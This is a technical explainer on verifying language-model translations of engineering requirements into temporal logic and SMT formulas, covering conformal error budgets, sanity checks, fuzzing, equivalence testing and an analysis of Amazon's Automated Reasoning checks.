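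The guarantee again follows from exchangeability. If the new formula is mixed in with the 200 old ones, each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. The rule can wrongly accept the new formula only if it is among the 20 least suspicious wrong formulas, so the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most 20/201.

On STL, this kept the share of instructions that ended in an accepted wrong formula to 6.9%, 9.7% and 9.4% for the three difficulty tiers, compared with 42–55% with no selection. With an ordinary conformal cutoff on the same scores, the share was 33–37%. That cutoff failed because it controls how often a correct answer would be accepted, which does little to limit how many wrong answers are accepted too.

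With the tiers pooled, the system accepted 34.7% of STL translations at the 10% budget. It could have accepted 62% with a perfect score and 21% by accepting at random, so its score achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

On LTL, no threshold could meet a 10% budget with all tiers pooled, so the system withheld every formula. When each tier was calibrated separately, only the instructions with at most two propositions still failed at 10%, and the smallest budget the data could support for them was 18.4%. The arm requirement has three propositions, which would put it in the middle tier, where 10% was feasible but 5% was not. A system should withhold a formula when it can't support the claim, but a team that hoped to automate its LTL specifications would still have to write the withheld ones by hand.

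To test what happens when the requirements change, Wang and colleagues applied the STL threshold from one tier to instructions from another. In the six mismatched combinations, accepted errors made up between 6.4% and 15.1% of all instructions, against a budget of 10%. A filter is meant to catch such cases before translation. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers and sets aside those that are unusually far from the most similar known instructions. With the filter, five of the six combinations were within budget. In the sixth, which applied the hardest tier's threshold to instructions from the middle tier, the filter set aside only 2.6% of the instructions, and accepted errors stayed at 15.1%.

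These drift figures are more useful for comparisons than for absolute claims. Two of the three combinations without a mismatch also exceeded the budget, at 12.5% and 13.7%, although the rates for the same tiers in the main results were 9.7% and 9.4%.

### A budget for all requirements, including the withheld ones

SCP-NL2TL bounds what Wang and colleagues call joint risk, the probability, over all incoming instructions, that a formula is both accepted and wrong. A withheld formula counts as harmless, so a system can meet its risk limit by withholding many formulas.

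An engineer who has an accepted formula wants to know how often accepted formulas are wrong, which is the joint risk divided by the acceptance rate. With a 10% budget and 34.7% accepted, up to 0.10/0.347 = 28.8% of the accepted formulas may be wrong. This is better than the 48% without selection, but few people would guess it from the phrase "10% risk". For a project with 50 requirements, the system would accept about 17 formulas, of which as many as five could be wrong on average, and leave the other 33 requirements to people.

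The 28.8% is also the figure that belongs in the error sum of the previous section, because the verifier only ever receives formulas that somebody has accepted. (Some of the errors will be formulas that are too strong, so it is an upper limit on t.)

Verification then narrows the accepted formulas to those that are proved. The joint bound still holds, since any formula that is accepted, wrong and proved is also accepted and wrong. But the error rate among proved formulas is measured over a still smaller set, so the bound limits it less. If only a fifth of all requirements end with an accepted and proved formula, a joint bound of 10% allows half of those formulas to be wrong.

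Sundarsingh and colleagues' bound is easier to use because their α covers every task, and both wrong formulas and translations that the user stops count against it.

### Correct on average, according to the reference

Both guarantees apply to the average over requirements. Suppose that a tenth of all requirements contain the word "until", and that a translator gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 5%, so it meets a 95% target, but the arm requirement, which contains "until", still has a 50% chance of being mistranslated. Calibrating separately for "until" requirements would expose the problem, but each group calibrated this way would need its own new set of labelled examples.

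The guarantees also hold only on average over possible sets of calibration examples. A team draws one set and gets one threshold, and the true risk at that threshold may exceed the budget. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the risk was above the budget for some splits of the data and below it for others.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A team would probably calibrate on old projects and translate requirements for a new one. If the provider updates the model, or an engineer improves the prompt, the old scores no longer apply to the translator. Sundarsingh and colleagues state that even the number of queries per step has to stay the same. If the team asks for a new translation whenever a proof fails, the formulas it ends up with are no longer a fair sample of what the calibration covered.

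"Correct" means that the formula agrees with a reference. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss a task in which a robot must avoid a region until it reaches a street, while delivering something. The word "while" allows two formulas that aren't equivalent. They chose the one that matched their reading and counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently creates a distribution shift, even if the sentences stay the same.

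If annotators wrote U for every "until", the arm's calibration set would label formula B as right and formula A as wrong. Calibration would then show, with 99% confidence, that the system repeats their mistake. The survey by Brunello and colleagues suggests that such labelling errors are a realistic worry. It found many ambiguous and incorrect formulas in FOLIO and in part of the MALLS test set, enough to distort the measured performance of models. This was despite FOLIO's formulas having been written by experts and checked for consistency by a theorem prover.

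A translated formula can miss the intent only if it differs from the reference formula or the reference is wrong. So if α bounds the chance that the two formulas differ, and r is the chance that the reference misses the intent, the chance of a translation error is at most α + r. If annotators get 2% of the references wrong, lowering α from 1% to 0.1% lowers this bound only from 3% to 2.1%.

### How many examples a small error rate needs

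The threshold rule also limits how small a budget can be. Let L₀ be the number of wrong formulas among the calibration examples that share the lowest, least suspicious score. The system has to accept or reject that group as a whole, so the smallest budget it can certify is

(L₀ + 1) / (n + 1)

Even if the lowest group contains no errors, n labelled examples cannot certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1). For the 200 examples used for each tier, that limit is about 0.5%. A project with 50 requirements needs an error rate of roughly 0.1% for each (see the previous section), and certifying that takes at least 999 labelled examples. One wrong formula in the lowest group raises the minimum to 1,999.

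| Error budget | Labelled examples needed, with L₀ = 0 | Time to label, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 99 | two working days |
| 0.1% | 999 | about four working weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | more than 80 working years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 999,999,999 | more than 80,000 working years |

More data helps only if the least suspicious formulas are nearly always right. On STL, a score based only on agreement among the five samples couldn't certify any budget below 27%, because about 160 of the 600 calibration formulas were unanimous and wrong. Ten times as many examples would have contained about ten times as many of these errors, so the limit would have stayed the same. Adding the back-translation score lowered the limit to 4.8% by separating formulas that had tied on agreement.

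The reference formulas would have to become more accurate as their number grew. If only ten of a million were wrong, their error rate r would be 10⁻⁵, and with a certified budget of 10⁻⁶ the bound would still be 11 in a million.

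## Automated sanity checks on a generated formula

Calibrating a translator to a small error rate takes more labelled translations than most projects will have. Sanity checks need no reference formula, because they look for formulas that would be suspicious for any requirement, such as one that no system can satisfy. The idea is older than language models. *ARSENAL* (2014) describes a system that extracted LTL from English and tested the result for consistency, satisfiability and realizability. The paper warns that an inconsistency could come from the people who wrote the requirements or from the translation.

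### Parsing and typing

A parser tests whether the formula follows the grammar, and a type checker tests whether every symbol exists and has the right type. Since LTL's atomic propositions are all true or false, type checking mostly means looking up names in a list. The type checker would reject a formula that used *arm_stopped* when the cell's list has *stop* instead. Both checks take time roughly proportional to the length of the formula.

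Automated sanity checks catch few of the errors that matter. *LTLGuard* describes a translator built on small open models and tests it on 70 requirements with reference formulas. With Qwen2.5-14B, the full system produced valid LTL 98.5% of the time and correct formulas 74.2% of the time. Of the 18 wrong formulas, only one failed to parse. Three smaller models each produced valid LTL 92.8% of the time, but their formulas were correct 57.1%, 38.5% and 35.7% of the time.

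A model can make more mistakes when it is forced to write grammatical formulas. When the researchers put the LTL grammar in Qwen's prompt and blocked ungrammatical output, valid syntax rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, but correctness fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. The long prompt was probably the cause, because including the grammar without blocking any output had cut correctness to 34.2%. Adding relevant worked examples raised correctness to 75.7%.

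### Satisfiability of the formula and its negation

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, and valid if every trace does. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, argue that model checkers should test both a formula and its negation for satisfiability. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no system can meet it. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is valid, so every system meets it. Either result must be due to an error. A valid formula is more dangerous because it always passes verification.

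Suppose the translator repeats a name by mistake and writes G(open → F open). This formula is valid because a door that is opening now already satisfies "eventually open". Rozier and Vardi use the same pattern as their example and point out that the vacuity checks described below would miss it.

An ordinary model checker can do the computation by trying to verify the negation of the formula on a universal model, which allows every possible trace. Any counterexample is a trace that satisfies the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the worst cases take exponential time. The automaton used in the search can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but a formula as short as A poses no difficulty.

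Rozier and Vardi also found that most programs then available for turning LTL into automata were research prototypes that often returned incorrect results without warning. Only SPOT seemed to them to be of industrial quality. These tools have had almost twenty years to improve, but some model checkers also use such programs, so an unreported error could make the model checker's verdict wrong as well as the sanity check.

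All five candidate formulas for the robot arm pass. A trace in which the door never opens satisfies all five, and a trace in which the door opens at step 0, the arm never stops and nobody presses reset violates all five. These two traces are enough to answer all ten queries, but they don't distinguish between the formulas.

### Consistency and redundancy of a set

A set of requirements is consistent if some trace satisfies all of them together. Testing this means running the satisfiability check on one long formula that combines them, so speed matters more. *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, by Rozier and Vardi, presents 30 ways to encode the problem and a tool that runs several in parallel and stops when the first one finishes. When a set is inconsistent, many solvers return an unsatisfiable core, a smaller subset that is already contradictory.

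Conditional requirements rarely contradict each other in this sense. Suppose another requirement becomes G(open → ¬stop), so that the arm must be moving whenever the door opens. That defeats the purpose of A, but the two formulas are consistent because the door might never open. They stay consistent even if the engineers add F open, since the operator could press reset at the moment the door opens. The solver reports a conflict only once the set includes F(open ∧ ¬reset).

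*LTLGuard* tests its consistency check on a set of requirements that includes such a trigger. The requirements are that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted, and that some request will be made. The system found the conflict. The researchers then reworded the second requirement in five ways, and for two of these the model mistranslated it as "no request is ever made". The set was still unsatisfiable, which the researchers count as detecting a translation error. This is generous, because a correct translation would have been unsatisfiable too. The error shows up only in the unsatisfiable core, which now contains two requirements instead of three. For two other rewordings, one version of the system joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which made the set satisfiable and hid the conflict. One set with a few rewordings is too little evidence to estimate how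 many wrong LTL formulas the check would catch.

A requirement is redundant if the others already imply it. To test this, a solver looks for a trace that satisfies all the others and violates the one in question. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example in which "p holds at some time from 0 to 10" is redundant next to "p holds throughout 0 to 20". For the arm, D is redundant next to A. If the two came from requirements that were supposed to differ, one of them was probably mistranslated.

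### VERIMED and the hemodialysis machine

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes the best-documented use of such checks on machine-written specifications. Its pipeline, VERIMED, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure, into a single SMT-LIB specification with 85 typed variables. A solver then ran four audits, which found that the requirements were consistent, all 39 conditional requirements had triggers that could occur, all 64 requirements could be violated, and 2 were redundant.

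One of the redundant requirements is that the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. A different requirement is that the pressure must always be at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Under both requirements, the pressure can never fall below the limit, so the alarm requirement adds nothing. The other redundant requirement covers dialysis fluid whose conductivity is outside the permitted range, which is already ruled out by a requirement that the conductivity stay within that range.

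Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to investigate, not as a final judgment. A plausible cause is that the translation turned a goal ("must stay within") into a constraint on every state the machine can be in. The engineer would then need to fix the goal, and deleting the "redundant" alarm would be a serious mistake.

To test whether VERIMED detects wrong meanings, Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each requirement by hand, with a changed threshold, a weakened trigger or a wrong action. The model translated each faulty version into a formula, which replaced the original in the specification. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing the faulty formula with the formula for the correct requirement, which a team that has only the faulty formula cannot do. The consistency audit caught none of the 64, because every altered set of requirements remained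 satisfiable. It passed a version that required the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold.

In another experiment, the model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. Accuracy after repairs was 98.5% when the solver returned a concrete counterexample to each rejected answer, and 55.4% when it returned nothing. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from the automatically generated specification, so these figures measure agreement with the translation, not whether the translation was right.

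VERIMED also translated each requirement five times, and for 12 of the 64, the formulas weren't all equivalent. Two requirements, for example, gave thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. After the model rewrote the English using the solver's examples as a guide, all the translations agreed. Someone still has to confirm that the rewritten requirements match what the engineers wanted.

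None of this tests temporal operators, which VERIMED doesn't have. Hall and Eiers say they can only approximate the requirement "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" with a condition on the current state. The arm requirement has almost the same wording. VERIMED would turn it into something like open → stop, and the differences between A, B, C and D would be lost before any audit ran.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

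A formula may hold only because its trigger never occurs. A quick test is to ask the model checker to prove G ¬open. The proof should fail, and the counterexample should be a run in which the door opens. The search takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model, and the test catches a door sensor wired to the wrong variable. The test misses D because the door does open in the model, but never at step 0.

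Vacuity detection, which checks whether parts of a formula affect the result, is more thorough. Purandare and Somenzi recount in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of properties, and that Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to richer logics. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* covers CTL*, which includes LTL, and tests every part of the formula. Under one definition, given in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, a part has no effect if the formula remains true in the system whatever replaces that part. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is either "true" or "false". This takes about one more model-checking run for each part.

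In one model, the door starts closed, the controller stops the arm at the step when the door opens, and the arm otherwise runs continuously until somebody opens the door again. Replacing "stop W reset" in D with "false" leaves ¬open, which is a claim about step 0 alone. This claim holds because the door starts closed, so the model satisfies D vacuously and the check exposes the missing G. The same replacement in A gives G ¬open, which fails on a run in which the door opens and the arm stops. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an interesting witness because it satisfies the original formula non-vacuously.

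The check also flags E, even though E is a correct formula. Replacing ¬reset in E with "true" gives A, which is equivalent to E, so ¬reset makes no difference in any system. Experienced users are familiar with this kind of alarm. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify systems don't consider every vacuity a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take so much computation to check that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

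C passes on this model only because the arm runs without a break. If the arm paused between jobs, "always eventually stationary" would be true whatever the door did. The check would then flag that *open* has no effect on C, while A would still pass. An engineer who investigated the warning might find the real error.

*Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) treats redundancy as the counterpart of vacuity for teams that have requirements but no model yet. When there is a model, a vacuity warning is harder to interpret because the fault may be in the model or its environment instead of the property, as Purandare and Somenzi point out.

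### Realizability

A formula is satisfiable if the controller and its environment could together produce a good run, and realizable if the controller can guarantee a good run whatever the environment does. In the robot cell, the environment chooses *open* and *reset*, and the controller chooses *stop*. A realizability checker turns the formula into a deterministic automaton and treats it as a game in which the two sides choose their signals at every step. The formula is realizable if the controller has a winning strategy. The check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Rozier and Vardi describe it as stronger than satisfiability but very demanding computationally.

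B is unrealizable because the environment can open the door and never press reset. But this result depends on which signals are assigned to the environment and which to the controller, and a language model can get this wrong too. If it lists *reset* among the controller's outputs, B becomes realizable because the controller can trigger the reset itself.

The other four formulas are trivially realizable because a controller that never moves the arm satisfies them all. For a more demanding test, the engineers could add that the arm must do some work while the door is closed, and that the brake needs thirty steps to stop the arm. The check would then reject A, the correct translation, because no controller can satisfy it, as in the earlier example of the slow brake, and would accept C, which is wrong, because a controller can satisfy it.

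The check has still found a real defect, but it is in the cell rather than the formula. No controller can meet the English requirement until someone fits a lock that keeps the door shut while the arm moves, so translating the requirement again won't fix the problem.

### Mutation and coverage

Coverage checks keep the formula fixed and change one detail of the model at a time, such as the value of a signal in one state. Each change requires another run of the model checker. If the formula still holds, it does not constrain that detail.

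When the tool makes the controller stop the arm one step late, A fails but C still holds, which is the flaw in C. A also holds under many other changes, such as the arm moving at the wrong speed or stopping at random while the door is closed, because A was never meant to cover those faults. The tool lists the changes under which a formula still holds, and a person has to recognise which one reveals a flaw in the formula.

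A tool can also mutate the formula by deleting or swapping an operator. Deleting F from C gives the stronger formula G(open → stop). If this formula also holds, the engineers learn that C is weaker than it could be for this system. It holds for the controller that stops the arm at once but fails for an arm that takes thirty steps to stop, so the engineers get no warning in the case where C's weakness is harmful.

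### Testing assertions against the code

Fuzz testing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use it to choose among translations into Java assertions, which are conditions that a program can evaluate while it runs. Their system, Monty, has a language model write five candidates for each English sentence, then puts them through three checks:

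1. A compiler rejects candidates that aren't valid code.
2. A fuzzer looks for inputs on which evaluating the assertion causes a crash.
3. The fuzzer looks for inputs on which the assertion is false.

A language model also translates each candidate back into English and scores how well its clauses match the original. One of the paper's sentences says that a list will contain the inserted element at the chosen position. A candidate for that sentence looked faithful and got a perfect score, but it crashed when the inserted element was null.

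Other tools often discard any assertion that fails in testing, on the assumption that the code is right. For the arm with the slow brake, that rule would discard A and keep C. Monty instead keeps the best candidate that passes and the best one that fails. It then shows the user an input on which the two give different results, and the user chooses the intended result.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes, using a program that knew the reference answers to simulate the user. In the main set of 416 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was correct 75.0% of the time. Monty barely changed the overall figure, to 75.7%, but 91.6% of the assertions it returned with a high enough score were correct, so most of the benefit came from withholding doubtful answers. The gain was smaller with a stronger model. On a subset of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's first attempt was correct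 90.6% of the time, and 92.6% of the assertions Monty returned were correct. These figures reflect both fuzzing and the clause scores, so they don't show how much the fuzz tests contributed.

Monty did badly when the English sentence was wrong about the code. On 66 such tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was right 11 times and Monty's choice only 5 times. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models are biased towards assertions that look valid. A safety team would want a translator that faithfully writes down a requirement even when the system violates it.

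### Example traces

The remaining check needs a person to describe a run of the system and label it acceptable or unacceptable. A program then evaluates the formula on that run and compares the result with the label. If the run consists of a beginning and a loop that repeats forever, the evaluation takes time roughly proportional to the combined length of the beginning and the loop, multiplied by the length of the formula. Of the checks in this section, only parsing takes less computation.

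Three of the four traces that first distinguished the candidate formulas are enough to reveal the faults in B, C and D. The table gives the results of the main checks. The vacuity check uses the model whose controller stops the arm immediately.

| Check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses, with known symbols | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Formula and negation both satisfiable | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
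| Door can open in the model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Every part affects the result | pass | not run (B is false on the model) | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| Realizable | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| Rejects: door opens at step 0, arm stops one step late | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Accepts: arm stops at once, operator never comes | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
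| Rejects: door opens at step 1, arm never stops | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

Engineers can also check a formula without writing out a whole trace. Schuppan, in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, lists two such tests, both of which use a satisfiability solver. The first tests whether a scenario is possible under the specification. For example, "the door opens at some point and nobody ever presses reset" is possible under A but not under B. The second tests whether the specification implies a property that the engineers expect. For example, A implies that the arm is stationary whenever the door opens, unless the operator is pressing reset at that moment, but C doesn't imply this.

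Labelled examples work well for simpler specifications. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), Chen, Babikian and colleagues had language models write programs that check text against requirements such as "an email address contains exactly one @". They tested the programs on strings labelled valid or invalid, and some of the Python versions classified every string correctly.

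A perfect score on examples is only as informative as the examples chosen. The obvious two for the arm are a run in which it stops at once and a run in which it never stops, and C classifies both correctly. Only a run in which the arm stops late reveals C's error, and an engineer who thinks to write that run has already noticed that timing matters.

### What a failed check proves, and what a pass is worth

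The checks differ in what a failure establishes. An unsatisfiable or valid formula is certainly a mistake. An unrealizable formula indicates a defect, but the defect may be in the English requirement, the assumptions about the environment or the assignment of signals. A formula that misclassifies a trace is wrong if the trace's label is right. Vacuity and redundancy warnings are weaker evidence of a mistake, as E shows, and a pipeline that automatically rejected every flagged formula would lose good ones.

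Passing these checks can't prove that a formula matches the intent, because every check except the last uses no information about the intent. Passing can still make an error less likely. If 5% of a translator's formulas are wrong and the checks catch half of those without rejecting any correct ones, 2.6% of the formulas that pass are wrong. If the checks catch as few errors as VERIMED's consistency audit did with its planted faults, the error rate among passing formulas stays at 5%.

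The kind of error a check catches matters as much as how many it catches. Inconsistency and unrealizability mostly indicate formulas that are too strong, and those tend to fail verification anyway. Checks that catch weak formulas are more valuable for safety. Without a person's examples, however, they catch only extreme cases, such as a formula that is always true or one that never applies, and they would miss C, which is weak in a less extreme way.

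## Comparing separate translations by testing whether the formulas are equivalent

Comparing formula C with a second translation can expose its flaw even if nobody thinks of a run that reveals it. If one translator returns C and another returns A, a program can find a run that satisfies one formula but not the other, without being given the correct formula.

### The procedure

1. Obtain several translations of the same requirement, from different models or from repeated runs of one model.
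2. Align the atomic propositions, so that each symbol means the same thing in every formula.
3. Test the formulas in pairs for equivalence.
4. Put equivalent formulas in the same group.
5. If one group is large enough, accept a formula from it. Otherwise reject them all, or escalate by showing a person a distinguishing trace and asking whether the system may behave that way.

Equivalence testing sorts the five candidate formulas for the arm into four groups: A and E together, and B, C and D each alone. A program that compared only the text would count five different answers.

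Translations can disagree because the instruction is ambiguous, even when no translator made a mistake. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, discuss an instruction that tells a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through the second place before it reaches the first. The user can resolve this by looking at a trace in which the robot does so and saying whether it is allowed.

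### Testing two LTL formulas

Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ and no trace satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. Each condition can be tested with a satisfiability check like those in the previous section. For each of the two combined formulas, a program builds an automaton and looks for a path to a loop that the automaton accepts. If there is one, the path and the loop together form a distinguishing trace, which satisfies one of φ and ψ but not the other.

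For A and E, both searches find nothing. The two formulas could differ only at a step where the door opens while the operator is pressing reset, and "stop W reset" is already true there.

For A and C, both searches succeed. Each cell in the two step columns lists the propositions that are true.

| Step 0 | Step 1 and every later step | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | *stop* | false | true |
| *open*, *reset* | none | true | false |

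The first trace is the dangerous one, in which the arm stops a step late. The second seems to count against A, because the arm never stops. An engineer who saw only the second trace might choose C, so the program should show one trace from each direction of the equivalence test.

Testing whether two formulas are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, like the satisfiability check. It can't be easier in general, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "false". Saha and colleagues compare formulas using the Python version of Spot, an automata library that Rozier and Vardi singled out for its quality.

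They use a variant of LTL in which traces end. The syntax is the same, but some formulas that differ on endless traces become equivalent on finite ones. For example, "eventually always stationary" and "always eventually stationary" both mean, on a finite trace, only that the arm is stationary at the last step. A tool for finite traces would treat H, under which the arm must eventually stop for good, as equivalent to a formula that lets it stop and start forever. The tool therefore has to use the same kind of trace as the verifier.

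### Testing two policies

Translators often express company policies and statutes in first-order logic with numbers, and an SMT solver replaces the automata. The solver searches for values that make one formula true and the other false. Suppose a policy gives a discount to visitors older than 65, and one translator writes "age > 65" while another writes "age ≥ 65". The solver returns age = 65. If it proves that no such values exist, the formulas are equivalent.

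In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran this test on rules from Texas statutes, and every query took less than a second. Formulas with "every" and "some" can be much harder to check, and a solver may time out or return "unknown". A pipeline should treat either result as a disagreement, because the solver hasn't established that the formulas are equivalent.

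### Agreeing on a vocabulary

Suppose that a second translator returns

G(door_opened → (¬moving W reset_pressed))

This formula is as good as A, but a program can't establish this because it treats the six names as unrelated. It reports that the formulas differ, giving a trace in which *open* is true and *door_opened* is false. Somebody has to add definitions that connect the two vocabularies, such as that *stop* is true exactly when *moving* is false. The program can then test whether the formulas agree on every trace that fits the definitions. If a language model writes the definitions, they are another translation that has to be checked.

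Renaming isn't always enough. A uses *open* for the moment the door opens, but a translator might instead use *door_is_open*, which stays true as long as the door is open. The definition connecting them then has to cover two steps: *open* is true when *door_is_open* is true and was false one step earlier.

These mismatches cause false alarms, but a shared name with two meanings is more dangerous because it causes false agreement. If two translators both write formula A, but one uses *open* to mean the door is currently open, the program reports that the formulas are equivalent. The translations differ only in their English definitions, which the equivalence test does not check.

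The usual solution is to give every translator the same vocabulary in advance. Saha and colleagues supply a list of propositions with English descriptions and send back any formula that uses a symbol not on the list. Amrollahi and colleagues drafted a vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it to nearly 200 predicates, and edited the result. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a compromise for checking a model's chain of reasoning. The translator tries the existing vocabulary first and adds declarations only for text it can't otherwise express.

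A fixed vocabulary makes formulas comparable, but it also makes some of the translation decisions for every translator. If the list wrongly defines *stop* as "the controller has sent the brake command", every formula that uses *stop* will contain the same mistake. A missing symbol has a similar effect. For a study of Virginia's driving laws, Saha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate a library of 352 propositions. One law lists several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. The resulting formula replaced the whole list with a single proposition and said only that the car is never "driving aggressively". Several translators could easily agree on that formula, because they were all given a symbol that stands for the hard part of the law. Agreement between formulas is therefore evidence about the operators and how they are combined, and somebody has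 to check the vocabulary separately.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The best-documented commercial use of cross-checking is Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services product that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and claimed more than 99% soundness. The details and figures below come from a revised version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues.

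The service first turns the policy into logic. It splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables, types and rules for each. If the output is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The service then combines the results, merging variables whose descriptions are similar by a numerical measure. It renames variables that share a name but have dissimilar descriptions, which guards against the false agreement described above.

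People can then vet the result in three ways:

- Linting: a program looks for unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that have nothing to do with one another.
- Inspection: people read the rules as formulas or as structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no language model can misstate a rule at this point.
- Testing: users supply questions and answers with the expected verdicts, or a solver generates test cases from the rules.

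The second stage checks an answer. In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The service translates the exchange into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). A solver finds that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the senior can buy discounted credits and get in for about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

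Three language models separately translate each exchange, using the policy's vocabulary. Each translated claim's confidence score is the share of the three translations that support it. By default, the service requires a score of 3/3. If the score is lower, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two differing translations, with a situation that is possible under one but not the other.

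An and colleagues describe this as a test of equivalence, but the algorithm in their paper tests implication in only one direction. A translation supports a claim if it implies the claim without contradicting the claim's premises, so a stronger translation counts as a vote for a weaker one. This is a reasonable way to find what all three models agree on, but it would be a bad way to choose a safety formula. If three translators returned A, B and D, the scores would be 1/3 for B, 2/3 for A and 3/3 for D, because B implies A and A implies D. The test would choose D, which constrains only the first step. For specifications, the test has to check implication in both directions.

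The redundancy also applies only to the chatbot's answers. A model translates each passage of the policy, which serves as the specification, only once. If that translation is wrong, three matching translations of an answer won't reveal the error.

### How to read 99% soundness

All but one of the researchers on the revised paper list an affiliation with Amazon Web Services, and they tested their own product. They started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about documents, with answers written by people. They made wrong answers by altering the correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. The resulting 563 cases aren't public. Nobody had vetted the machine-written policies. The researchers ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions in total.

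| Agreement needed | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Soundness | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 205 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

Soundness here is 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals. It resembles the joint risk that Wang and colleagues bound, and has the same weakness, because a system that approved nothing would get a perfect score. An and colleagues chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone who holds an approved answer needs to know the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 5.6% (10 of 179) under the strictest rule and 7.8% for a single translation.

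Most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers. If the service had used one translation and discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 of those would have been wrong, for a soundness of 99.2%. Comparing the translations reduced the number of wrong approvals to 10. That is a real but small improvement on these counts, and it meant withholding 85% of the valid answers instead of 72%.

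Other methods approve far more of the valid answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended thinking but without formal logic, approved 55% of them, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, slightly more than under the strictest rule. Its soundness was lower, at 97.1%, mainly because it approved almost four times as many answers as that rule did.

An and colleagues argue that a withheld answer isn't a failure, since the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the service's approval rate from 9% to 46%, but the service itself judged the revisions. On 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, it approved one revised answer after up to ten rounds, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

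Human vetting may help more than redundancy. Several person-hours of work on an airline's refund policy raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 in 13 to 0 in 20. Twenty approvals are too few to establish a low error rate, since a true rate of 14% would produce no errors about 5% of the time. But the vetting did uncover problems that comparing answers could not have solved. For instance, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

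### When solvers agree and formulas don't

Running the verifier on each formula and comparing the verdicts takes less work. In the previous section's model, the controller stops the arm as soon as the door opens. A, C, D and E all hold in that model, so the verifier returns "satisfied" for four of the five formulas, although those four fall into three groups with different meanings.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call a translation into an SMT formula "verdict-preserving unfaithful" if it gets the same solver verdict as a reference formula but isn't equivalent to it. Changing "greater than" to "less than" often produces such a translation, because both versions can be satisfiable. They prove that a score based only on the verdict can't separate these translations from correct ones with the same verdict, because both get the same score. Its AUROC for telling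 them apart is therefore 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Despite the theorem, comparing verdicts can still be useful in practice, because many wrong formulas get a different verdict. LINC, an older system that votes on verdicts, made only one wrong approval out of 76 in Amazon's test, though it failed to produce a usable translation for 41% of the decisions. The verdict can be enough if the only question is whether one answer is right. But a safety formula has to remain correct when engineers change the controller, so agreement on today's controller is not enough.

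Two translations with unrelated mistakes can still pass an equivalence test, because all contradictory formulas are equivalent to one another, and so are all formulas that are always true. For this reason, Singh and colleagues checked that their reference formulas were satisfiable. In general, the satisfiability checks should come before the comparison.

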